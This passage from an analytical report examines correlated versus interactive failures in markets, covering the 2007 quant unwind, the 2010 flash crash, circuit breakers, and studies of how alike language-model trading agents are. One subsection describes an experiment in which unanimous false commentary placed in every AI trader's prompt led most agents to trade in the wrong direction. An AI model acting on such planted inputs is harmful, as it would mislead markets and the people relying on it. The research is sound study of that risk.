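Total selling grows by 30% each round because the matrix's largest eigenvalue is 1.3, and a shock dies out only if every eigenvalue is below 1 in absolute value. Someone who tested either type alone would measure a growth factor of 0.5 and conclude that it was stable.

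The types needn't affect each other equally. If each unit B sells makes A sell 1.6 units, and each unit A sells makes B sell only 0.4, the growth rate is still 30%, because it depends on the two cross-effects only through their product. Type A then eventually sells twice as much as type B.

Similar agents can produce the same runaway feedback. The deleveraging loop of August 2007 is the case with one type of agent, where the matrix reduces to the single number k. The mathematics of response therefore doesn't require diverse agents, which complicates a neat pairing of 2007 with similarity and 2010 with interaction.

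### Interaction in August 2007

The first fund's liquidation in 2007 caused losses at funds with similar portfolios only because its selling moved prices. Rothman, a bank analyst quoted by Khandani and Lo, wrote that risk models had understated the danger because they did not account for quantitative managers becoming "our own asset class, creating our own contagion".

A different kind of trader may also have mattered, if Khandani and Lo are right that high-frequency funds stopped making markets on 8 August. They call the different kinds of market participant "species", a term from an earlier paper by Farmer and Lo. Their simulated market maker lost more than three times as much on 8 August when it held each position for an hour as when it held for five minutes, although holding longer earned more in most other weeks. Prices kept moving the same way for the whole hour, which is consistent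 with a shortage of traders willing to bet on a reversal but does not prove one.

Losing one species that absorbs selling could turn a shrinking sell-off into a growing one. Suppose, again with invented figures, that for every dollar of net selling in one round, leveraged funds sell $1.20 in the next and market makers buy $0.50. Net selling then shrinks by 30% a round, and an initial $100 million falls to about $3 million after ten rounds. If the market makers leave, net selling grows by 20% a round and reaches about $620 million after ten rounds, even though the funds follow the same rule as before.

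August 2007 was therefore an interactive failure among similar agents, perhaps made worse when a different type of agent withdrew. The failure was also correlated, which explains why quantitative funds lost so much while most other investors barely noticed.

### Was 2010 a crash of similar algorithms?

Several recent papers about AI cite the crash of 6 May 2010 as a warning about similarity among agents. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* presents it as a case of algorithms "sharing similar heuristics". *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* groups it with the 1987 stock-market crash and the 2007 unwind as background for its work on synchronised selling. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) mentions it under "destabilising dynamics", which it defines as many agents acting in unison and disrupting the environment they share.

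Others cite the May 2010 crash as a case of interaction. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) uses the phrase "algorithmic collision". Cliff and Northrop stress that the official report blamed no software bug, and that independently built and managed systems together produced a failure that none of their owners had foreseen. *Large-scale Complex IT Systems* (2011) makes the same argument, but Cliff co-wrote it, so the two count as roughly one opinion. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) falls between the correlated and interactive explanations. It discusses the crash under non-linear dynamics, but adds in a footnote that instability in such cases can come from agents with similar strategies acting on the same signals.

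Some evidence does support the view that similarity among the algorithms contributed to the May 2010 crash. The 16 high-frequency accounts all kept small positions, and as a group they cut them while prices were falling. A firm that keeps its positions small can absorb little selling, and sixteen such firms tend to reach their limits together. The systems that posted prices for individual shares are a stronger example, because separate firms had given them much the same rule of stopping after a large price move. *Heterogenous criticality in high frequency finance* (2021) interprets the official report as saying that hard risk limits automatically halted most participants, while some high-frequency firms carried on because their algorithms still calculated that trading was profitable.

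In 2010, the high-frequency firms as a group bought nearly as many contracts as they sold. Between 2:41 and 2:44 their net sales were only about 1.4% of the contracts they traded, and in the "hot potato" seconds their net purchases were under 1%. They could trade with each other only because some were buying while others were selling. They shared a rule against holding anything for long, which made them respond to one another. In 2007, the similar funds were all trying to sell the same shares, so the buyers had to come from outside the group.

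The 16 firms also made up only part of the market. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* cites Kirilenko and colleagues when it uses the 2010 crash as a precedent, but their paper describes five fairly distinct clusters of traders in the E-mini market.

*AI-Driven Alpha Decay* (2026), a preprint, estimates that the correlation between trading algorithms was about 0.85 during the crash, compared with 0.45 in calm markets, and infers that algorithms become more alike under stress. If both figures are right and each trader's own orders vary as much as before, the variance formula implies that the standard deviation of the average order rises by only about 37%. That is a small increase for a crash in which prices fell 5% in minutes, so most of the extra movement must have come from larger orders or a thinner order book.

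More fundamentally, a high correlation during a crash doesn't show that traders are alike, because both kinds of failure produce one. In the two-type example, A starts out selling 100 contracts and B none, and within five rounds they sell almost identical amounts because each drives the other. Anyone who measured their correlation over the whole episode would find it high and might conclude that they ran the same software. Trading rules rarely change within a quarter of an hour, and Kirilenko and colleagues found that the high-frequency traders' pattern didn't change as prices fell.

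On balance, 6 May looks like an interactive failure in a mixed population, though it included correlated withdrawals. August 2007 is a better precedent for similar agents getting into trouble together.

### Alike or unlike, common input or mutual response

Both crashes are easier to classify if we ask separately whether the agents are alike and whether they err because of something outside them or because of each other. The last two columns of the table give the expected results of two experiments in a simulated market. One replaces a faulty shared input with a correct one, and the other lets agents trade as before but stops their orders from moving prices.

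| Agents and cause | Example | With the input corrected | With no price impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alike, common input | Ten funds run one model on one database, and a wrong earnings figure makes them all buy a bad share | Harm stops | Harm continues |
| Alike, mutual response | Leveraged funds with similar portfolios push each other into selling, as in August 2007 | Harm continues | Harm stops |
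| Unlike, common input | Market makers, arbitrageurs and human traders all pull back because a price feed mixes old prices with new, which may have happened on 6 May | Harm stops | Harm continues |
| Unlike, mutual response | A volume-based seller, firms that resell quickly and arbitrageurs set off each other's orders, as on 6 May | Harm continues | Harm stops |

Prices make this sorting harder than the table suggests, because a price is both an input that every trader shares and a product of their trades. Funds' trades change a share's price but don't change a wrong earnings figure, so a rule such as "sell after a 5% fall" is a response to other sellers even though it looks like a response to data. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* gives an example with the same ambiguity. A seller cuts its price slightly, and a large population of similar shopping agents switches to it at once.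 The initial rush is unison, but the problem becomes feedback once the seller reacts to the rush and the agents react to the seller.

Real episodes can move between rows of the table. In August 2024, Japan's Nikkei 225 index fell 12.4% in a day after a modest interest-rate change by the Bank of Japan. *AI-Driven Alpha Decay* attributes part of the fall to algorithms that were closing carry trades, in which investors borrow cheaply in one currency to buy assets in another. On that account, news that reached everyone at once started the selling, and similar positions kept it going. Cliff and Northrop imagine how the flash crash could also have moved between rows. If prices had collapsed just before the New York close, with no time to rebound, traders in Tokyo would have seen a record one-day fall with no public explanation. Cliff and Northrop think those traders would have sold, and that Europe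 would have followed. The misleading closing price would then have been a common input for people who had no part in the original crash. This is speculation, but it shows how much the harmless ending depended on the time of day.

#### Evidence that would settle it

The available data for 2007 don't show each fund's positions at the start of August or when it cut them. If the cuts began on the same morning, before the funds had lost money, several managers had probably interpreted the bad news from credit markets the same way, which Khandani and Lo could not rule out. If each fund's cuts followed its own losses, the funds were responding to each other.

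Records exist for 2010, but they are incomplete. Kirilenko and colleagues had to combine accounts into groups to protect confidentiality, so outsiders cannot calculate the correlation among the 16 high-frequency firms. Their timestamps were also recorded only to the nearest second, so a chain of responses can look like simultaneous action. Finer timing helps to separate the two. If orders in New Jersey follow a price change in Chicago by the few milliseconds a signal needs to travel between them, they are responses to it. Orders that appear in both places at once point to a third cause.

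Finding out what would have happened that afternoon without one type of trader requires a simulation. Deleting that type's trades from the record would be a poor substitute, because everyone else would have traded differently. Aldrich and colleagues ran such a simulation, comparing the market with and without a large seller. Another useful experiment would replace one type with copies of another. In the example with coefficients of 0.5 and 0.8, replacing type B with more of type A would make the shock die out, assuming that the enlarged type A still halved its selling each round. In the example with market makers, replacing them with more leveraged funds would make the outcome much worse.

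A model can include both channels. *Understanding Flash Crash Contagion and Systemic Risk* (2018) simulates an order book to represent how algorithmic trading moves prices in a crisis. It tunes the order book to sometimes produce flash crashes and connects it to funds that own the same assets. The traders in the order book affect how far a forced sale moves the price, and the overlap between the funds' holdings determines which funds lose money as a result.

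### Does diversity steady a population?

Ecologists have argued about a version of this question for decades. The case for diversity begins with the variance formula. When some species do badly in a drought and others do well, r is low and their total varies less. Ecologists call this the portfolio effect. In a market, diversity can also supply an absorber, a type of trader that buys when the others sell, as market makers usually do.

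The case against is mathematical. In 1972 the ecologist Robert May considered S species that would each recover from a disturbance if left alone, at a rate of 1. He let each affect a random fraction C of the others, with effects that could be positive or negative and had a standard deviation of s. For large S, the community almost certainly returns to its balance if

s × √(S × C) < 1

and almost certainly doesn't if the left side is above 1. With s = 0.2 and C = 0.5, the limit is 50 species. Forty would be stable and sixty would not, although every species is as steady on its own as before.

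May's result surprised people who thought complicated ecosystems were more robust. It assumes that species affect each other at random, but real species don't, and those that live together today have already survived together for a while. It also assumes that each link stays equally strong as species are added. If each species instead affects more neighbours more weakly, the ecosystem need not become less stable. Similarly, a new kind of fund might add new reactions to a market, or it might only take over business from existing funds.

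Diversity among agents also differs from diversification within each one. Every fund can be well diversified while the funds are nearly all alike. A fund that spreads its money over several hundred shares lowers its own risk but overlaps with more other portfolios. Khandani and Lo make this point about 2007, warning that unwinding such portfolios could affect many other types of investor.

Engineers object to variety for a different reason, that it makes their methods unreliable. Cliff and Northrop describe the financial markets as a "system of systems", whose parts have separate owners, grew up without an overall plan and keep changing. They doubt that traditional engineering can be relied on here, because it assumes something closer to a single design. They draw on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that serious failures are practically inevitable where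 parts interact in complicated ways and are tightly coupled, meaning that a disturbance in one reaches the others before anyone can step in. On this view, variety is dangerous mainly when combined with speed. The same mix of traders working by telephone would have had time to notice that nobody wanted to keep the contracts.

Their best illustration is London's Millennium Bridge, a footbridge that opened in June 2000 and closed two days later for two years because it swayed when groups of people walked across it. The structure was sound, and the people were only walking. The usual explanation is that walkers adjusted their steps to the sway and so reinforced it. On that explanation, the bridge is a mix of correlated and interactive failure, much like the two crashes, because the walkers resembled one another but the instability arose from their interaction with the bridge, which was quite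 unlike them.

A long run without accidents is weak evidence that such systems are safe. Cliff and Northrop cite the sociologist Diane Vaughan's work on the space shuttle. Before the loss of *Columbia*, 64 missions had survived strikes from loose insulation, and NASA staff came to treat the strikes as a routine maintenance issue, although the design allowed for none. Vaughan calls this the normalisation of deviance.

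Adding an unlike agent therefore lowers the population's average correlation, but it also adds a row and a column to the response matrix. Whether the population ends up safer depends on the new entries, and pairwise tests may not reveal it. Suppose each type halves its own selling every round and causes each other type to sell 0.3 times as much as it just sold. Any two types together have a growth factor of 0.5 + 0.3, or 0.8, so shocks fade. With three types, the factor is 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.3, or 1.1, so shocks grow. An examiner who tested each type alone and in every pair could approve all three. Partly for this kind of reason, Cliff and Northrop want governments to build simulations of whole markets, on the scale of national weather forecasting, that could estimate how likely various collapses are before one happens.

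## The safeguards markets adopted and which failure each one stops

Five weeks after the crash of 6 May 2010, the SEC approved rules for halting trading in a single share, without waiting for simulations of whole markets. Over the next decade, regulators and exchanges added price bands, new triggers for market-wide halts, checks on orders and a shared record of trading. Nearly all of these rules act on one share, one order or one firm, and none of them would have done much in August 2007.

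### Price bands for single shares

A circuit breaker is a rule that halts or limits trading when prices move too far or too fast. The first version after the flash crash halted trading in certain shares when their price moved 10% within five minutes, according to WatersTechnology's *SEC Approves Circuit Breaker Revamp*. The halt began only after a trade at the bad price, so one typing error could stop trading in a healthy company's shares. In April 2011 the exchanges proposed a replacement that blocks trades at such prices. The SEC's *Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2019) made the replacement permanent after about seven years as a pilot.

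The replacement, Limit Up-Limit Down (LULD), keeps trades within a band around the share's recent price:

band = reference price ± reference price × percentage

The reference price is the average price of trades over the previous five minutes. It stays in place for at least 30 seconds and changes only if the new average differs by 1% or more. For shares above $3, the band is 5% for companies in the S&P 500 and Russell 1000 indexes and for heavily traded exchange-traded funds, and 10% for most others. The 5% band doubles in the last 25 minutes of the day.

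If a large company's share has a reference price of $40, nobody can trade it below $38. According to the LULD Plan website, a 15-second "limit state" begins when the lowest price any seller will accept drops to $38. Trading carries on if, within that time, buyers take everything on offer at that price or the sellers cancel their orders. Otherwise the share's main exchange pauses trading for five minutes and can extend the pause by another five.

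On 6 May 2010, some sell orders traded at one cent because the firms that normally posted prices had withdrawn. A price band with a lower limit of $38 would have held those orders at that price while the firms checked whether the prices were real. This pause stops forced sales from using up the remaining bids and triggering more forced sales.

A slower fall can stay within the band because the band follows the price down. If trades are evenly spaced, a share that falls 1% a minute is about 2.5% below its five-minute average. The delay in updating the reference price can add up to another 1%, so the share could lose 10% in ten minutes without touching a 5% band. E-minis fell at about that pace between 2:41 and 2:44 p.m. on 6 May, so trading in a share falling at the same rate would probably not have paused during those minutes.

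US shares entered a limit state 97,195 times in 2025, and 10,763 of these (11.1%) led to a pause, according to the LULD Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026). That is about 43 pauses a day, and 22.5% more than in 2024. About 65% were in shares of smaller companies priced at $3 or more, while the thousand or so largest companies together averaged fewer than one a day. The committee, which represents the exchanges and the brokerage industry's regulator, sees no need to change the bands. Its figures are good evidence that most limit states end within 15 seconds, but weaker evidence that the bands prevent crashes, because nobody knows how many of those shares would have recovered anyway.

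The bands have so far applied only from 9:30 a.m. to 4 p.m. The SEC's *Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026), issued in August, extends a simpler version to trading between 9 p.m. and 4 a.m., expected to begin on 6 December 2026. The overnight band is 20%, measured from the day's closing price or the last evening trade before 7:45 p.m., whichever gives more room. It stays fixed all night, so it limits even a slow fall, but a $40 share could still drop to $32. Trading won't pause automatically when a price reaches the band, although the main exchange can halt the share until morning. The wider band could matter because overnight markets are thin, with less than 1% of US share volume. Gupta's *Nasdaq, NYSE to begin 23-hour US stock trading on December 6* cites a finance professor's estimate that gaps between buying and selling prices have been about three times as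 wide overnight as in the daytime.

### 24 August 2015

On the morning of 24 August 2015, a sharp fall in prices at the opening tested the bands across the whole market. SEC economists counted 302 exchange-traded funds, out of 1,569, that fell far enough to pause. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* gives the SEC's total for all securities as 1,278 halts. Of these, 1,058 were in 327 exchange-traded products (a slightly wider category than exchange-traded funds), or more than three per product on average.

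Arbitrageurs can keep a fund's price in line with the shares it holds only while both are trading. That morning, the New York Stock Exchange's own safeguards kept nearly half of the shares the funds held from trading at the opening. Without current share prices, funds were hard to value, and an arbitrageur who bought one cheaply could not sell the underlying shares to cover the risk.

Missing share prices can't be the whole explanation. InvestmentNews also reports extreme swings in the fund that tracks the Nasdaq 100 index, although every Nasdaq share opened on time that day. The SEC economists found that a fund's size, usual trading volume, past volatility and usual order book depth did not predict whether it would pause. In a group of 20 very similar funds, a model based on volume spikes, drops in liquidity, turnover and correlation with the S&P 500 correctly separated all the funds that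 paused from those that didn't. Four variables can fairly easily separate 20 funds perfectly, so this result is tentative. But it suggests that a fund's ordinary trading record was a poor guide to its behaviour that morning.

The episode suggests that a halt can do harm. A pause stops one share's fall, but it also removes a price that other programs use and a market where they hedge. The exchanges later revised how paused securities reopen. Some limited the reopening price and extended the auction when the price would fall outside the limit. In March 2020, exchange-traded products with this arrangement were less likely than those without it to pause again soon after reopening, although the two groups also differed in other ways.

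The exchanges then proposed a LULD Plan amendment that would have put almost every exchange-traded product in the group with the 5% band. The SEC rejected it in September 2024 (Federal Register, 2024), so the bands on less traded funds remain at 10%.

### Market-wide halts

US exchanges introduced market-wide trading halts in 1988, after the Dow fell 22.6% in one day the previous October. By 2010 the first halt was triggered by a 10% fall in the Dow. On 6 May the Dow was down about 9% at its worst, so trading in shares continued. A 10% fall would not have stopped trading either, because that halt did not apply after 2:30 p.m. and the steep part of the crash came later.

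The rules that replaced it, which the SEC's *Notice of Filing of Amendment No. 1 and Order Granting Accelerated Approval* (2022) made permanent, are based on how far the S&P 500 falls from its previous close. Before 3:25 p.m., a fall of 7% halts trading in all US shares and share options for 15 minutes, and a fall of 13% halts it again for 15 minutes. A fall of 20% at any time closes the market for the day. These triggers would probably have halted trading during the crash of May 2010.

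Market-wide circuit breakers halted trading four times in March 2020, as fears about the Covid-19 pandemic spread. The times and prices come from the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021).

| Date | Time of the 7% halt | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.01% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.58% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.18% | −12% |
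| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.83% | −5.2% |

The index fell further after each halt. This is what one would expect if investors were selling because of the pandemic, since 15 minutes without trading does not change the news. The halts exist to slow a fall and give buyers time to arrive, so the further declines do not mean they failed.

On that narrower test, the Working Group concluded that the halts calmed the market without doing harm. All 9,000-plus listed securities stopped on time, every S&P 500 share reopened within 15 minutes of a halt's end, and second-by-second price swings soon subsided. But the group was judging its own system, since it consisted of the exchanges and advisers from large trading and investment firms. It compared the halt days with January 2020 and other volatile days that spring, none of which had a 7% fall, so the comparison can't show what would have happened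 without a halt. Price swings also often subside after the first minutes of trading.

Other research is a little less favourable. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found that the March 2020 halts raised volatility and widened the gap between buying and selling prices immediately after trading resumed. They also increased trading volume, particularly purchases of the shares that had fallen most. A study by the exchanges' global trade group, summarised by Investment Executive, found steadier returns and less selling pressure, but also wider gaps. Market makers seem to have been more cautious after the halts, while other buyers were more willing to buy.

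The links between markets were again a weak point. CME halted the related futures by hand about a minute after each share halt began, and roughly 4,400 contracts traded in the meantime. In three of the four cases, futures had reached their overnight limit of 5% before the share market opened, so traders could not use them to find a lower price. In October 2020 CME widened that limit to 7% and began reopening futures five minutes before shares, which gives share traders a price to work from.

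### Whether a halt draws prices towards it

Investors who expect trading to halt after a 7% fall may hurry to sell at 6%, because they could be unable to sell during the halt. If enough of them do, their selling pushes the price down to the threshold and worsens the fall the halt was meant to stop. This "magnet effect" would be an interactive failure caused by a safeguard, because each seller rushes in response to what the others might do.

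Market-wide halts may add to selling if their triggers are too low or too close together. The first US halts came on 27 October 1997, when the Dow fell 4.54%, enough under the rules of the time to stop trading for 30 minutes. After trading resumed, the Dow reached the second trigger in 24 minutes, and the market closed for the day. Many people in the industry thought the low triggers, the small distance between them and the prospect of an early close had added to the selling. China had a worse experience in January 2016, when it introduced a 15-minute halt at 5% and a full close at 7%. Both were triggered on two of the first four trading days, and the authorities then dropped the system. A committee advising the SEC cited the Chinese evidence that year when it recommended raising the US trigger from 7% back to 10%.

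The MWCB Working Group disagreed that there was a magnet effect, because prices in March 2020 fell well past 7% instead of settling there. This is a fairly weak test, since the magnet effect concerns how prices fall towards the threshold. On 9, 12 and 16 March there was hardly any of that fall to observe, because trading halted within six minutes of the opening, and within a second or two on the 16th. The fall was slower on 18 March, when prices took about two hours to reach the 7% threshold.

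The group has better evidence from two days when the S&P 500 turned back just before a trigger. On 11 March it fell 6.07%, short of the 7% trigger. On 16 March, after trading reopened, its loss for the day reached 12.18%, short of the 13% trigger. A weak pull toward the triggers is still possible, but a strong one would probably have carried the index to at least one of them. The distance between triggers may explain the contrast with China, where the trigger for a short break was only two percentage points from the one that ended trading for the day. Nobody knows how traders would behave near the US market's 20% trigger, which has never been reached.

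### Checks on orders and firms

Another group of safeguards is meant to stop harmful orders before they reach the market. Since 2011 the SEC's market access rule, 15c3-5, has required brokers who connect clients to an exchange to run automatic checks on every order. The checks reject orders that exceed a client's credit limit or appear to have the wrong price or size. Knight Capital, a US trading firm, broke the rule in August 2012, when faulty software sent millions of unintended orders in 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million.

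The rule would not have stopped the large sale of 6 May 2010, because it covers brokers in shares and the sale was in futures. A similar check for futures would not have stopped it either, since the seller could afford the trade and sent the order in small pieces.

The EU's rules are broader. RTS 6, which has applied since January 2018, requires firms to test a trading algorithm away from the live market before using it. They must check that it won't contribute to disorderly trading and that it keeps working in stressed conditions. Firms must also have a kill function to cancel all their outstanding orders at once, and must review their systems every year.

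Britain kept its own version of these rules after leaving the EU, and an error on 2 May 2022 exposed a weakness in how one bank applied them. A trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell shares worth $58 million. According to the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), a British regulator, he made an input error that created an order for $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked $255 billion of it. The remaining $189 billion went to an algorithm designed to sell in portions over the rest of the day, which sold $1.4 billion across European exchanges before the trader cancelled the order. Sweden's main share index briefly fell by about 8%. There were probably fewer buyers than usual because of a public holiday in Britain. In 2024 the FCA and a second British regulator fined Citigroup a total of £61.6 million.

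A hard limit on order size would have stopped the Citigroup order, because the order itself was a mistake. Most of the orders on 6 May 2010 were not individually mistaken, so to find the danger in them, competing firms would have to test their programs together, which RTS 6 does not require.

Another problem with kill functions is that they cancel bids as well as offers. If many firms trigger them after similar price moves, the firms all withdraw at once, much as the systems that posted share prices did in 2010. Each firm would be safer, but the remaining sellers would find fewer bids in the order book.

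Since December 2010, market makers in US shares may no longer post stub quotes, which are placeholder quotes far from the market price. Their quotes for large companies normally have to be within 8% of the best price available. These two smaller measures prevent trades at absurd prices when buyers disappear, but they don't make anyone willing to buy in quantity.

The other measure is the consolidated audit trail, to which exchanges and brokers report every order, change, cancellation and trade in US shares and listed options. Unlike the futures records that Kirilenko and colleagues studied, it includes cancelled orders. But it doesn't cover futures, so investigators of another crash that began in E-minis would still have to combine two sets of records. In February 2025 the SEC stopped requiring the names, addresses and birth years of individual investors, and that July a federal appeals court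 struck down the order that set out how the industry would pay for the audit trail.

### Crowded positions

Trading halts triggered by a falling index would not have taken effect on the worst days of August 2007, because unwinding market-neutral portfolios pushes some shares down and others up and can leave an index unchanged. The S&P 500 rose on 7 and 8 August, and even its 2.95% fall on the 9th was less than half the drop needed to trigger a halt today.

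Price bands on single shares would also have done little in August 2007. On Wednesday 8 August, the worst day for Khandani and Lo's simulated market maker, it lost an average of about 0.19% per five minutes, far less than a 5% band. Some individual shares moved much further than that average, but the damage came from small moves that continued in the same direction all day. A five-minute pause would also have left each fund with the same debts and the same need to sell.

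Limits on leverage directly reduce the need to sell. The deleveraging loop strengthens with the square of leverage, so a cap weakens the loop by a larger proportion than it reduces leverage. The timing of a limit matters as much as its level, because a lender who lowers it while prices are falling forces more selling. Lenders set their limits to protect themselves, and no US rule puts a general cap on hedge fund borrowing. In the EU, regulators can limit a fund manager's leverage if they think it threatens the financial system.

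Regulators can now see more than they could in 2007. Advisers to large US hedge funds report their funds' exposures, borrowing and lenders every quarter on a confidential document called Form PF. Since December 2023 they have also had to report within 72 hours if a fund loses 20% or more of its value over ten business days. That rule would have helped little in August 2007. The simulated fund with leverage of 8 to 1 would have passed the 20% threshold on Thursday 9 August and had until Sunday to report, by which time Friday's rebound was over. Officials could find similar exposures beforehand by adding up the quarterly reports across funds, but they would also have to act on what they found. In September 2025 the SEC and CFTC postponed a further set of changes to the form by a year.

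Crowding measures such as MSCI's use prices and other indirect signs to estimate how many other managers hold the same positions, which nobody knew in 2007. No rule requires anyone to respond to these estimates. The measures could also help cause a rush to exit if many funds use the same one and close their positions when it reaches the same level.

### Safeguards and failures compared

In the table, a safeguard counts as addressing a failure if it can interrupt the failure or make it less likely, even if it can't prevent it.

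| Safeguard | What sets it off | Failure it addresses | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit Up-Limit Down | A share's price reaches its band | Interactive | Slow falls, and broken links between funds and their shares |
| Market-wide halts | The S&P 500 falls 7%, 13% or 20% | Interactive; slows correlated selling | Unwinds that leave the index unchanged |
| Stub-quote ban | Always in force | Neither; limits the worst prices | Does not create buyers |
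| Market access checks | An order exceeds a limit or looks mistaken | Neither; stops one faulty firm | Reasonable orders that combine badly |
| Algorithm tests under RTS 6 | A new or changed algorithm | Neither, for the most part | Other firms' reactions |
| Kill functions | A firm decides to stop | Neither; stops one faulty firm | Many firms may withdraw together |
| Consolidated audit trail | Always in force | Neither; helps to explain both afterwards | Futures |
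| Leverage limits set in advance | A fund seeks to borrow more | Both | Limits that tighten during a fall make it worse |
| Confidential fund reports | The end of a quarter, or a large loss | Correlated, if regulators act on them | Too slow for a crisis lasting days |
| Crowding measures | A manager or regulator consults them | Correlated, as a warning | Users may all respond in the same way |

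## Experiments with populations of AI trading agents

Most research on AI trading agents tests whether one agent makes money. In the survey *Agentic Trading* (2026), Xia, You and colleagues count 80 systems tested in backtests, simulations, benchmarks or live trading. Only 47 of the 80 studies explicitly allowed for trading costs. A backtest replays old prices, which don't change in response to the agent's orders, so it misses the same danger as the tests that EU rules require of trading firms.

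A smaller group of studies examines how alike the models are and what happens to prices when many of them trade in one market. Almost all of these studies use simulated markets, and the two most useful are both from September 2026.

### How alike language models are

Agents that run on the same model will resemble each other, but models from different companies also share many mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong answers. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, against a third by chance. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the figure was 42%, against about 13% by chance. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to more than 99% of the questions both got wrong,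 although the researchers knew of no public connection between them. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even after the researchers accounted for models having the same developer or similar designs.

Raw agreement is a poor measure of likeness, because two models that are usually right will usually agree. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with

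κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

where chance agreement is what two independent models of the same accuracy would produce. Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If they were independent, both would be right 64% of the time and both would pick the same wrong answer about 1% of the time, so chance agreement is about 65%. If they actually agree on 75% of questions, κ is about 0.28. A value of zero means they are no more alike than chance would make them. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model only with others in its band from different developers. Similarity rose with accuracy, and more steeply among models trained to follow instructions.

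Both studies draw on the same public leaderboard, run by the company Hugging Face, so they are less independent than they look. They also cover models from early 2025 or before, and choosing a wrong answer in an exam is very different from selling a share. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, cite a measurement closer to trading, in which ten AI forecasters in a prediction market were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. By the variance formula, that implies an average correlation of about 0.68.

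*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* measures likeness in trading decisions directly. One of its five authors is Andrew Lo, who co-wrote the two studies of August 2007. The researchers gave seven models 64 market situations that differed in the gap between price and underlying value, the recent price trend, volatility and analysts' opinions. They averaged five answers from each model in each situation and split the resulting order into two parts:

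order = g × (value − price) + residual

The number g measures how strongly a model trades on the gap. If the value is $120, the price is $100 and g is 1.2, the gap accounts for an order to buy 24 shares. A model that buys 30 has a residual of 6, which may come from the trend, the analysts or the model's training. The researchers estimated each model's g on one set of situations and calculated residuals on another. Then they measured how closely the residuals moved together in each of the 21 pairs of models.

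Pairs of more capable models had more closely correlated residuals, whether capability was measured by scores on a general knowledge and reasoning exam or by ratings from a website where people compare models' answers. Neither measure tests financial skill. Exam scores and whether the two models shared a provider together explained 58% of the differences in correlation between pairs. With ratings in place of exam scores, the figure was 47%. Sharing a provider made no detectable difference on its own. The average residual of a very large group of such models would still have a variance of 0.010, known as the risk floor, compared with 0.021 for a single model. Averaging any number of these models would therefore reduce variance at most about as much as averaging two independent ones.

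The finding about providers conflicts with that of Kim and colleagues, who found that sharing a company raised agreement on errors by 2 percentage points among the 71 models and by nearly 7 among the 349. The trading study probably had too few models to detect an effect of that size. Its appendix lists eight models, two from each of four companies, but the experiment used seven, so only three or four pairs can have shared a provider. More importantly, both studies indicate that buying models from several companies is not enough to make a population diverse.

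The link with capability is more convincing because it appears in all three studies, but the 21 pairs come from only seven models, so they are not independent observations. Residuals also aren't necessarily mistakes, since two models that sensibly respond to the same analyst's opinion will have correlated residuals. A weak model's erratic answers will correlate with nothing, so some of the apparent rise in conformity could come from more capable models answering more consistently.

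### Sound information and false commentary

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* tested whether similarity among traders harms a market by simulating 100 rounds of trading in a single asset. The asset's true value started at $100, jumped to $120 in round 33 and dropped to $90 in round 66. AI agents received a slightly inaccurate signal of that value. They traded alongside "noise traders", who buy and sell at random, and a market maker with a fixed gap of 0.5% between its buying and selling prices. Each run used only one AI model, and its share of the traders ranged from none to all.

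When AI agents had sound information, the average gap between price and value fell steadily as their share of traders rose, for all three models. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite traded most strongly on the gap and had the smallest average error, about $1.33 when every trader was an AI agent. The error was $1.69 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and $2.10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was the most capable of the three by both measures but traded most cautiously. Correlated behaviour improved prices here because every agent pushed the price in the same, correct direction.

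The researchers then put eight pieces of market commentary into every agent's prompt in every round. In one version, the comments were generic and pointed in different directions, and the AI traders still priced the asset better than noise traders did. In the other, all eight falsely claimed that the value signal was 25% to 30% too high. Pricing error rose with the share of AI traders and reached five to seven times the noise-trader baseline when AI traders made up the whole market.

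The false comments did damage by often leading agents to trade in the wrong direction. When the true value jumps to $120 and the price is still near $100, an agent should buy. An agent that believes the signal is 25% to 30% too high takes the value to be about $92 to $96, so it sells. With mixed comments, 100% of orders moved the price towards the true value. With the false comments, that share fell to 68% for the Gemini model, 54% for Haiku and 42% for Sonnet.

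This is a simple case of correlated failure, in which one bad input led to the same mistake everywhere. The test was also severe, because the comments were unanimous, appeared in every round and told agents to trade on the lower estimate. The experiment therefore partly measures obedience to the prompt. Each setting had only three runs, compared with five in the experiment without commentary. Because the price responded to the average order per trader, a larger population would not have moved it more. The study shows what happens as AI agents replace other traders, but it does not test the effect of adding more agents, a limitation noted in the paper.

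No run mixed models, so whether diversity would have helped is a theoretical question. The paper's appendix splits the residual variance into a part shared by agents on the same model, a part shared by all agents because they see the same information or start with the same portfolio, and a part unique to each agent. If these are 30%, 20% and 50% of the total, two agents on the same model have a correlation of 0.5, and two on different models have a correlation of 0.2. Mixing models can therefore bring the average correlation down toward 0.2, but not below it, however many models take part. Putting false commentary in every prompt increases the part shared by all agents. The calculation may also overstate the benefit of mixing models, because it assumes that different models' habits are unrelated, while the comparison of 21 pairs suggests that capable models from different companies share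 some habits.

### Markets that mix several models

Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, did mix them. They repeated a laboratory experiment from 2008 in which six people forecast the price of an asset for 50 periods, with AI agents in place of the people. The forecasts themselves set the price:

price = (average forecast + 3) / 1.05

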